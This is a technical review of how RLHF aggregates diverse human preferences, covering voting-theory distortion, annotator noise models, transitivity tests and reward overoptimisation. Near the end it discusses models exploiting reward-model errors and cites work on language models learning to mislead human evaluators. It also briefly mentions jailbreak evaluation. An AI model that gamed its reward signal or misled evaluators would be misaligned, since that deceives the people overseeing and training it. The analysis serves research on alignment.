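| Answer | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
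| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Y beats X in 50.2% of direct comparisons. Against Z, however, X wins 57% of comparisons and Y only 52%. Y ranks above X if Z makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but X ranks above Y if Z makes up 4%. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data would not resolve the disagreement, because each ranking is correct for the way its data were sampled.

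Borda scores also tend to favour compromises. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so they rank first, even though their average utility is 1 and the other two average 1.33. That might be reasonable for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same summary, but the developer would not have chosen it deliberately.

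Annotators could also exploit Borda voting. Someone who wants A to come first can gain by voting against A's closest rival, even if they like that rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives annotators the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit does rank answers by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent across answers and have the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. Tastes that vary in this way act like ordinary noise. The condition fails when some answers are more divisive than others, as information about Pell Grants would be.

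### Evidence that annotators really disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. They set aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

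The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
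| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators may share a bias towards longer answers on the whole, but they also differ in how much detail they want. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error.

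The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and their agreement on the labels was moderate (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A difference in length gives annotators something to disagree about, but it doesn't show that each would vote the same way again.

Repeated votes can show whether annotators differ from each other more than their own choices vary. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven annotators compared 750 pairs of videos made by six AI systems. One annotator judged every pair twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while agreement between different annotators averaged 66.9%.

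If everyone had the same preferences and wavered as little as this annotator, they would agree with one another about 90% of the time. A rough calculation shows how far apart their preferences must be. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which two annotators lean the same way, and suppose all pairs are equally hard and all annotators equally steady. Then

$$0.897\,q + 0.103\,(1 - q) = 0.669,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.71$. On these assumptions, two annotators lean in opposite directions on 29% of pairs, and wavering explains only a minor part of their disagreement.

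But the person who repeated the task was a co-author of the study, and may have been unusually careful or remembered some of the videos. The other six may be less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who compared chatbot answers repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, about as often as different people agreed about the videos. If that figure were typical of chatbot data, this inconsistency could account for nearly all the disagreement between annotators. That share probably varies a great deal between tasks, and a developer can measure it only by having several annotators repeat some of their comparisons.

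Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. They tried to identify divisive pairs by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. Bradley-Terry models achieved between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when trained on every individual vote. The gaps were about as large on pairs that split the annotators as on pairs that didn't, although divided votes should in theory shrink them.

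### Distortion, and how the curve causes it

These examples show that RLHF can choose badly for a diverse population, but not how badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity from voting theory. They give every user their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for all. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio

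$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained system}},$$

taken over all possible populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user votes only once. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of choosing the worst answer over the best, which makes β about 4.6. Suppose also that 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority's strong preference for A and the majority's weak preference against it then balance almost exactly, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50–50. No method can use these votes to distinguish A from the others, although A's average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

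The bend in the logistic curve causes this loss. Near a gap of zero, the win rate rises at a rate of β/4 per unit of utility, or 1.15. Over the full range, from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1, it rises by only $\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.49$. Weak preferences therefore move the vote more, per unit of utility, than strong ones do. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}} \approx 2.34.$$

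Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below this ratio when each user votes once and there are many possible answers. If the curve were a straight line, the two rates would be equal and votes would reveal average utility exactly.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It drops the scores and treats training as a game between two systems, where a system wins by giving answers that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, no alternative system allowed by the rules wins more than half the comparisons against the trained one. In the voting circle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

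The proof uses the bend in the curve only once. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u - v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \left(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)v.$$

Let $U$ be the average utility of the Nash system and $U^*$ that of the best allowed system. The Nash system wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one, so the left-hand side, averaged over users and answers, is at least zero. Hence $0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}U - (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2})U^*$, and $U^*/U$ is at most the ratio above.

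RLHF does worse, especially when the trained model is required to stay close to its starting model.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible guarantee, one vote per user | β/2 | β/2 |

The exponential figure comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the system can give. An example with β = 4.6 again has three answers, A, B and C. For 96.5% of users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth nothing. For the other 3.5%, B is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. A beats C 4.3% of the time and B beats C 4.4% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A, even though A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons. If the starting model almost never gives C, and the limit on drift prevents it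 from learning to, RLHF moves it towards B, whose average utility is a sixth of A's. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not sampled independently.

These are worst cases, and this one requires comparisons between answers that look very different from the starting model's own. Developers often have people compare answers from the model they are training. Gölz and colleagues know only that RLHF's distortion can reach about β in that situation, and they leave open whether it can go higher.

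Nash learning doesn't fix the original example either. A wins 53% of comparisons with B, so without a limit on drift the Nash system always answers A, as RLHF does. Rescaling the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 makes β equal to 10 and gives B an average utility of 0.4, against 0.12 for A. The ratio is 3.3, which is within the guarantee of 5 at β = 10.

### How random choices reveal intensity

Noise in people's choices can also help, because people with strong preferences waver less, so the frequency of their choices reveals how much they care. Suppose the users in the original example were much less consistent, with β = 0.1. The majority would pick A only 55% of the time, while the minority would pick B 73% of the time. A would win just 44% of comparisons, and the fitted model would correctly rank B higher. With no noise, A would win 60%.

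Gölz and colleagues also consider this good news for voting theory. In the classic analysis, voters always vote for the option they prefer, so votes don't indicate how strong their preferences are. Borda voting then has infinite distortion, and the distortion of even the best randomised rule grows with the number of options. With Bradley-Terry choices, Borda's distortion is at most about β²/4, regardless of the number of options. As β approaches zero, the distortion bound for Nash learning approaches 1, the best possible value, but detecting such faint preferences takes more votes.

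This benefit depends on the noise model being accurate for individuals. If people waver mostly because of inattention, their wavering reveals nothing about the intensity of their preferences. For example, if everyone in the noiseless case answered at random a fifth of the time, the vote for A would fall from 60% to 58%, and the majority would still prevail. Some people's choices may also be too consistent to reveal much about intensity, judging by the steady annotator in the video study.

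### Alternatives and the data they need

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each answer. One version, Thurstone's Case III fitted by a neural network, gives each answer its own mean and spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this approach on a dataset in which half the votes were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that ranked answers by a pessimistic score, near the bottom of each range, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. When the same model ranked answers by their average scores, the figure was 32%, so the improvement came from treating disagreement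 as a reason for caution.

These models can learn from anonymous single votes, but richer data seem to help. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on several votes per pair, each marked as a slight or significant preference. Their models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at detecting divisive pairs, which is better than the standard models but still modest. A developer also can't tell from a wide range of predicted scores whose preference to follow.

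Another approach is to learn a separate reward function for each type of user. Anonymous pairwise votes are not enough to identify the types, and Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that this takes rankings of at least three answers. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each vote to one other vote by the same person is enough to partially correct DPO. If every type of user gives feedback on every pair of answers, they can recover the policy with the best average utility, but their DPO-style method learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no DPO-style method can do better, so using the rest of the data requires separate reward models, which take more compute to train and more space to store.

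Aouad and colleagues keep the data as they are and change the loss. Their sign estimator chooses the scores that agree with the most votes, regardless of the size of the score gaps. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair favours the answer with the higher average utility, so the estimator gets the order right. In a simulation with artificial users based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still choose A in the original example, because the utilities of a mild majority and a strong minority are not spread symmetrically. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces loss functions that reproduce different voting rules, so that a developer can choose one deliberately.

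Nash learning needs no information about who cast which vote, but it needs a model of how often people prefer any answer to any other, which is harder to learn than one score per answer. Its guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, using a system that can answer members of different groups differently. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The method requires the developer to define the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to.

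Knowing more about users can also raise the best achievable result. If half of users want only A and half want only B, a system that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them on average, while one that recognises the two types can satisfy them all. However, Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some links between these methods and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

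### The case that RLHF works well enough

RLHF has produced very popular chatbots despite a long list of theoretical failures. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Voting theorists usually want a rule to choose the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head, whenever there is one. Borda voting can fail to choose it, but Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF does choose it if exactly one person judges each pair.

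With one vote per pair, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1. An answer's total wins are then the number of rivals it beat, so an answer that beat all of them has the highest possible total. Many datasets have only one vote per pair because annotation is expensive.

The guarantee is weak because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If 53% of users would choose A over B, the only recorded vote still goes to B almost half the time, and the theorem then guarantees that B ranks first. Where one labeller ranks all the answers to a prompt, as in Ouyang and colleagues' data, the Condorcet winner is that labeller's favourite. The theorem also assumes that every answer can have its own score, whereas a neural network shares information between similar answers and so averages over annotators again. There may also be no Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, even with three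 labellers, a voting cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. A winner can still exist if the cycle is among weaker answers.

Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's good behaviour "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on labels. For datasets with several votes per pair, they suggest replacing each pair's votes with the majority choice before fitting the scores. This guarantees that a Condorcet winner ranks first, but discards the size of the majority, which is the only sign in the votes of how strong the preferences are.

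A different defence is that voting theory may be a poor guide to reward models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays an objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce endless variations on an answer and developers collect new data as the model changes. A system could avoid the dilemma in the original example if it could write a version of A that also satisfied most of the minority. Whether training finds such an answer depends partly on whether the reward model can identify it, and a reward model trained on pooled votes has little information about what the minority strongly wanted.

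## What preference data can reveal about the noise

Because the standard noise assumptions often fail, a developer might try to learn the noise model from data, together with the utilities. With enough votes, the developer can rule out a particular link function or the assumption that everyone shares one scale. But the developer can't detect some errors from people's choices, however many choices are recorded.

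### Bad choosers and people with opposite tastes

Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time. At least three explanations fit.

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses | Picks of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers, by a gap of 1.39 | Usually picks the better one (β = 1) | 80% |
| Shorter answers, by a gap of 1.39 | Usually picks the worse one (β = −1) | 80% |
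| Neither | Clicks on the longer one out of habit | 80% |

A chatbot trained to write longer answers would please the first of these people, annoy the second and make no difference to the third. More votes would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not help determine which explanation is correct.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do. The paper models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into the behaviour $p(R)$ and contains all the person's mistakes. The argument has four steps.

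1. Assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. This is generous, and it means that collecting more data cannot help.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some useless explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does.
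4. If $p$ and $R$ explain the behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that reads every reward with its sign reversed. The reversal adds very little to the description, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

An explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Step 3 holds because applying $p$ to $R$ in any explanation produces the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into one of the useless explanations, so no explanation can be much shorter than the useless ones. The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short, since in a contrived language a one-character program could output any chosen explanation.

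Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever an AI system does, there is a reward function compatible with the person's behaviour under which the system's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

### Whether simplicity might still work

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is clearly more complex than the useless ones, so a learner that favoured simplicity would reject it. They give three informal reasons. Human biases are detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers sway how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Ideas about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

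These reasons show that a sensible account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour it explains. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, describing the goals and the imperfections may be the shortest way to describe what people do. A similar argument would also be a problem for physics, where the useless explanation that "the laws do nothing and the initial conditions list every event" fits all the evidence.

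One answer is that a sensible account has to specify which choices are mistakes, and a bare description of behaviour doesn't include that information. I find the conjecture the weakest part of the argument, but step 4 doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, its mirror image would be only slightly longer.

### Assumptions that break the tie

None of this makes people's preferences unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few weak ones will be enough to infer preferences.

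A developer only needs to know the right answers to some questions to test whether the annotator in the table reverses every preference. If the annotator usually finds the right answers to these golden questions, β is positive on them, which rules out a complete reversal. The test is weaker evidence about pairs whose answers nobody knows, because an annotator who is reliable on easy pairs may still be misled by length on hard ones.

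Another option is to fix the goal and learn the errors. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole pattern of behaviour at random, with better patterns more likely, so four days of route A make a fifth more likely. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, this model predicted real players far better than Boltzmann rationality, using observations from a single game of under three minutes. But the model assumes the reward is known. A developer who didn't know what the walker wanted couldn't tell whether they were repeating a mistake or preferred route A, perhaps because it was prettier.

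Learning both the errors and the goals has also proved difficult in practice. Shah and colleagues tried to learn them in two separate steps but ran into significant practical problems, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

### Mixtures of annotators

Anonymous paired votes hide differences between people even if nobody makes mistakes. The populations below would produce identical votes on every pair.

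| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Favourite of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A-B-C, half rank C-B-A | 50% | 50% | 50% | A or C, never B |
| Half rank A-C-B, half rank B-C-A | 50% | 50% | 50% | A or B, never C |
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | Each a third of the time |

Asking people for their favourite of the three tells the populations apart. This illustrates why identifying types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, a result by Qin and colleagues that Raheja and Pochhi cite. In a related result, Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who cast each vote, no method that minimises a total loss over the data, as reward-model training does, can reliably estimate even how much users differ over a given pair.

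*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) seems to contradict this. It proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is identifiable from pairs, except in special cases that would almost never arise by chance. Counting unknowns and equations shows how this is possible. With $n$ answers, two groups have $2(n-1)$ free scores, plus one number for their relative size, and each pair of answers gives one equation. Four answers give seven unknowns but only six equations, while five give nine unknowns and ten equations, which can be enough.

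This theorem, by contrast, assumes an exactly logistic curve within each group. If real annotators follow a slightly different curve, the discrepancy may look like evidence of a second group. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two annotators from votes without names attached in a toy experiment, but only after the researchers had supplied the correct model of how the annotators chose. The theorem also requires exact win rates for every pair, which datasets with one vote per pair do not contain.

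*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) studies mixtures of groups that rank options by applying Luce's rule repeatedly, choosing a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Some of these mixtures cannot be identified even from rankings, and one of the paper's main positive results requires at least six options. The paper warns researchers to be very careful when interpreting the fitted parameters.

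Forced choices also conceal non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that a better fitting method can't separate these from other kinds of disagreement, because anonymous either-or votes don't contain the necessary information. It considers asking annotators the same question more than once and allowing them to abstain. Repeated questions distinguish firm disagreement from wavering, but someone who is guessing and someone who wavers evenly between two real opinions would each give the same answer again only half the time. A "no preference" button might separate them, because the person with two real opinions might not use it. The paper also cautions that a lasting disagreement may not be about values and that an abstention may not mean that the options are incomparable.

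### How much a wrong model costs

If the data cannot fully determine the noise model, developers will always use one that is somewhat wrong. Three papers on inverse reinforcement learning examine how much this error matters, and they seem at first to disagree.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known rewards and various biases, such as short-sightedness or overestimating their control over chance events. A learner that modelled the bias correctly could often infer more about the rewards from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true at some strength of every type of bias except one based on prospect theory. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward settings, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about its rewards. A driver who planned only three steps ahead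 sometimes left the road to overtake, which showed how much it valued speed.

When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. This loss was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

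*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the human model. It measures the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and increases the more they differ.

Their pessimistic theorem applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and under every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities only at the recorded actions. There is no reason to expect real people's biases to line up with a dataset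 in this way. The theorem also does not apply directly to paired comparisons, because a vote between two answers isn't a continuous action.

Their optimistic theorem assumes that a single reward fits best and that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards by at least some amount $c > 0$ everywhere. This must be true of both the person and the model. Then

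$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence},$$

where the average is over the situations that the person encounters, at the true reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

How useful this is depends on $c$. For a single Bradley-Terry gap $d$, the curvature is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. It equals 0.25 at a gap of zero but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so if gaps can be that wide, the multiplier $2/c$ is about 300. An annotator with a lapse rate violates the condition, because the log-probability of a wrong pick levels off at wide gaps instead of falling at an increasing rate. The error can still be moderate without the guarantee. In the earlier example with 10% random answers, the plain model gave a gap of 2.20 when the true one was 2.83.

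Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. They treated this program as the true human and tried to infer where the landing pad was. The error shrank as the assumed model got closer to the program, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but they had to infer only one number, the pad's position.

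Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors do no harm at all. They assume unlimited data, finitely many situations and actions, and a person who takes every action at least occasionally. They prove the following:

- A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality identifies the best behaviour correctly for every possible reward if and only if the person takes the best actions most often. The shape of the curve doesn't matter.
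- It ranks all possible behaviours correctly if and only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational. The assumed β may be wrong, but the person's β must be the same in every situation.
- A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors in its model.
- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future, or about how the world responds to the person's actions.

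The result of RLHF with a drift penalty depends on the size of every gap in reward between answers, not only on which answer is best. The second, more demanding condition is therefore closer to what RLHF requires, and it fails if β varies between questions.

The three papers are compatible because they measure different things. Skalse and Abate count it as a failure if a person is even slightly more short-sighted than the model assumes, because for some rewards the learner will get the best behaviour wrong. They still expect the learned behaviour to be nearly right when the discount is nearly right. Under the conditions of the optimistic theorem by Hong and colleagues, a small enough mismatch in behaviour means a small error in the reward. If the person is very short-sighted, the mismatch is large, and the learner can do as badly as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

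None of them establishes how small is small enough for human annotators. Hong and colleagues give a formula for short-sightedness, but it is very loose. If the model discounts each future step by a factor of 0.99 and the person by 0.98, with two actions and rewards of at most 1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 200, which is far too large to be informative.

### Testing for a single scale

Some failures of the noise model do show up in votes. The most general test uses three answers. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires

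$$P(A \succ C) \;\ge\; \max\big(P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\big).$$

Any model with one shared scale and one rising curve has this property, because A's lead over C is the widest of the three gaps and a rising curve gives the widest gap the highest win rate. A dataset that fails the test therefore rules out every such curve, including the logistic and the Gaussian.

The earlier example of unequal noise fails strong stochastic transitivity. A beat B in 56% of votes and B beat the reference answer in 88%, so the rule requires A to beat the reference in at least 88%. A did so in only 73%. The votes contain no cycle, so they still pass weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat the reference at least half the time. With 100 votes on each pair, the 15-point shortfall is about 2.7 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a triple chosen in advance, but 50 answers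 form 19,600 triples, and many will fail by chance.

Researchers therefore need to know how many cycles to expect. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' taste in films, compares the number of cycles with the numbers produced by coin flips, which make a quarter of all triples circular, and by votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

A further test checks whether groups with different but consistent rankings could have produced the votes. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) calls this the mixture model of transitive preference. No consistent ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ranking agrees with at most two of the three. In any mixture of consistent rankings, the three win rates can therefore add up to at most 200%. A cycle of three two-thirds majorities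 just meets this limit, while a cycle of three 75% majorities breaks it. The example of unequal noise adds up to 171% (56 + 88 + 27), so a mixture of groups could have produced it too, and the test cannot identify which was the cause.

### Testing the curve

These tests need many votes on the same pairs, but a calibration test works with one vote per pair. The developer holds out some votes, fits the model to the rest, and checks its predictions against the held-out votes. If the scores are right but 10% of answers are random, pairs with a predicted win rate of 99% will have an actual rate of about 94%. The developer can also replace the logistic curve with whatever rising curve fits best. If the new curve predicts the held-out votes better, the logistic shape was wrong.

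A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be badly wrong about particular questions. In the earlier example, the annotators were right 90% of the time on most questions and 10% of the time on the rest, so a model that predicted 70% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated. Held-out votes also can't expose a bias that all the annotators share, because the votes contain the same bias.

A close fit can also be meaningless. Suppose 250 people ranked Thurstone's 13 nationalities and ethnic groups by drawing lots. Each pair would split close to 50–50, and a Thurstone scale that gave every group the same score would miss the percentages by only about 2.5 points on average. Case V missed the real answers of Thurstone's 250 pupils by 3.6 points, so random rankings would have appeared to fit the model better than real opinions did. The scores would hardly differ, which would be the sign that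 something was wrong.

### Results for language models and for people

The most thorough recent transitivity tests used language models' choices, so they are not evidence about human annotators. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

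The models failed strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain on nearly every task, even with the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The average shortfall beyond chance across triples ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

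Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model switches between several consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own lapse rate, and it generally predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. But switching can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B failed the transitivity test on the moral dilemmas, half-lives and populations, yet they found only one ranking in each case. Several language models also appeared to have multiple rankings of city populations, where the differences must reflect confusion about facts. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like multiple rankings.

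The same mixture, fitted to human votes on the moral dilemmas from the public Moral Machine experiment, split the votes into three groups. The largest group, with 59% of the votes, tended to favor sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to favor sparing doctors and executives. The paper reports no transitivity test for the human votes, and the split depends on the logistic curve being right within each group.

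The closest human equivalent is Xing's finding of inconsistent triples in Chatbot Arena votes. Those votes come from a large crowd, so they do not show whether any individual is inconsistent. Testing one annotator the same way would take hundreds of votes on the same few pairs, and the annotator would soon remember their earlier answers.

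## What optimisation does to errors in a learned reward

A trained reward model gives each answer a fixed score. The difference between this score and the answer's true value is the proxy error. Unlike errors from careless clicks, which vary from one vote to the next, the proxy error is the same every time the model scores that answer. A system trained for high scores can therefore find answers that the model scores far above their true value and keep producing them.

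Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate the true reward $R^*$, the reward that human evaluators give, $R^{\text{human}}$, and the reward model's score, $R^{\text{train}}$. The proxy error is then

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = (R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}) + (R^{\text{human}} - R^*).$$

The reward model mispredicts the evaluators' judgments because of too little training data, unfamiliar answers or a wrong model of human noise, and some of those judgments are themselves mistaken.

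### Choosing the top score also chooses a large error

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 above the average, and all of that difference is error. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore tends to select one with a large positive error.

Real answers differ in quality. Let $V$ be an answer's true value, measured from the starting model's average, and let $X$ be the error, so that the score is $V + X$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the total score is $t$, a true value of $v$ requires an error of $t - v$, and the likelihood of that combination is proportional to

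$$e^{-v^2/2}\, e^{-(t-v)^2/2} = e^{-t^2/4}\, e^{-(v - t/2)^2}.$$

As a function of $v$, this is a bell curve centred on $t/2$, so

$$E[V \mid V + X = t] = \frac{t}{2}.$$

On average, the best of 100 answers now scores 3.5 but has a true value of 1.8. A perfect reward model would have picked an answer with a true value of 2.5. The score is about twice the true value, but choosing from more answers still helps, because the best of 10,000 scores 5.4 and has a true value of 2.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for unequal variances, in which the true value's share of the score is $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X))$. If the error $X$ has four times the variance of the true value $V$, the true value makes up a fifth of the score.

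A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers is a poor guide to how its errors affect optimisation, because optimisation selects from the few highest-scoring answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and the performance of the trained system. An error can also do harm without giving a bad answer the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer that scores above the starting average but below the best answer.

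### When a very high score is almost surely error

The Gaussian result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$. One example, also with variance 1, has density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$.

An answer that scores 10 might have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. With Gaussian errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as the second case. With the heavy-tailed error, the second case is about 18,000 times as likely as the even split, because one huge error is more likely than a large error and an exceptional true value together.

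The table shows the expected true value at each score, with $V$ Gaussian in both cases.

| Score | Gaussian error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

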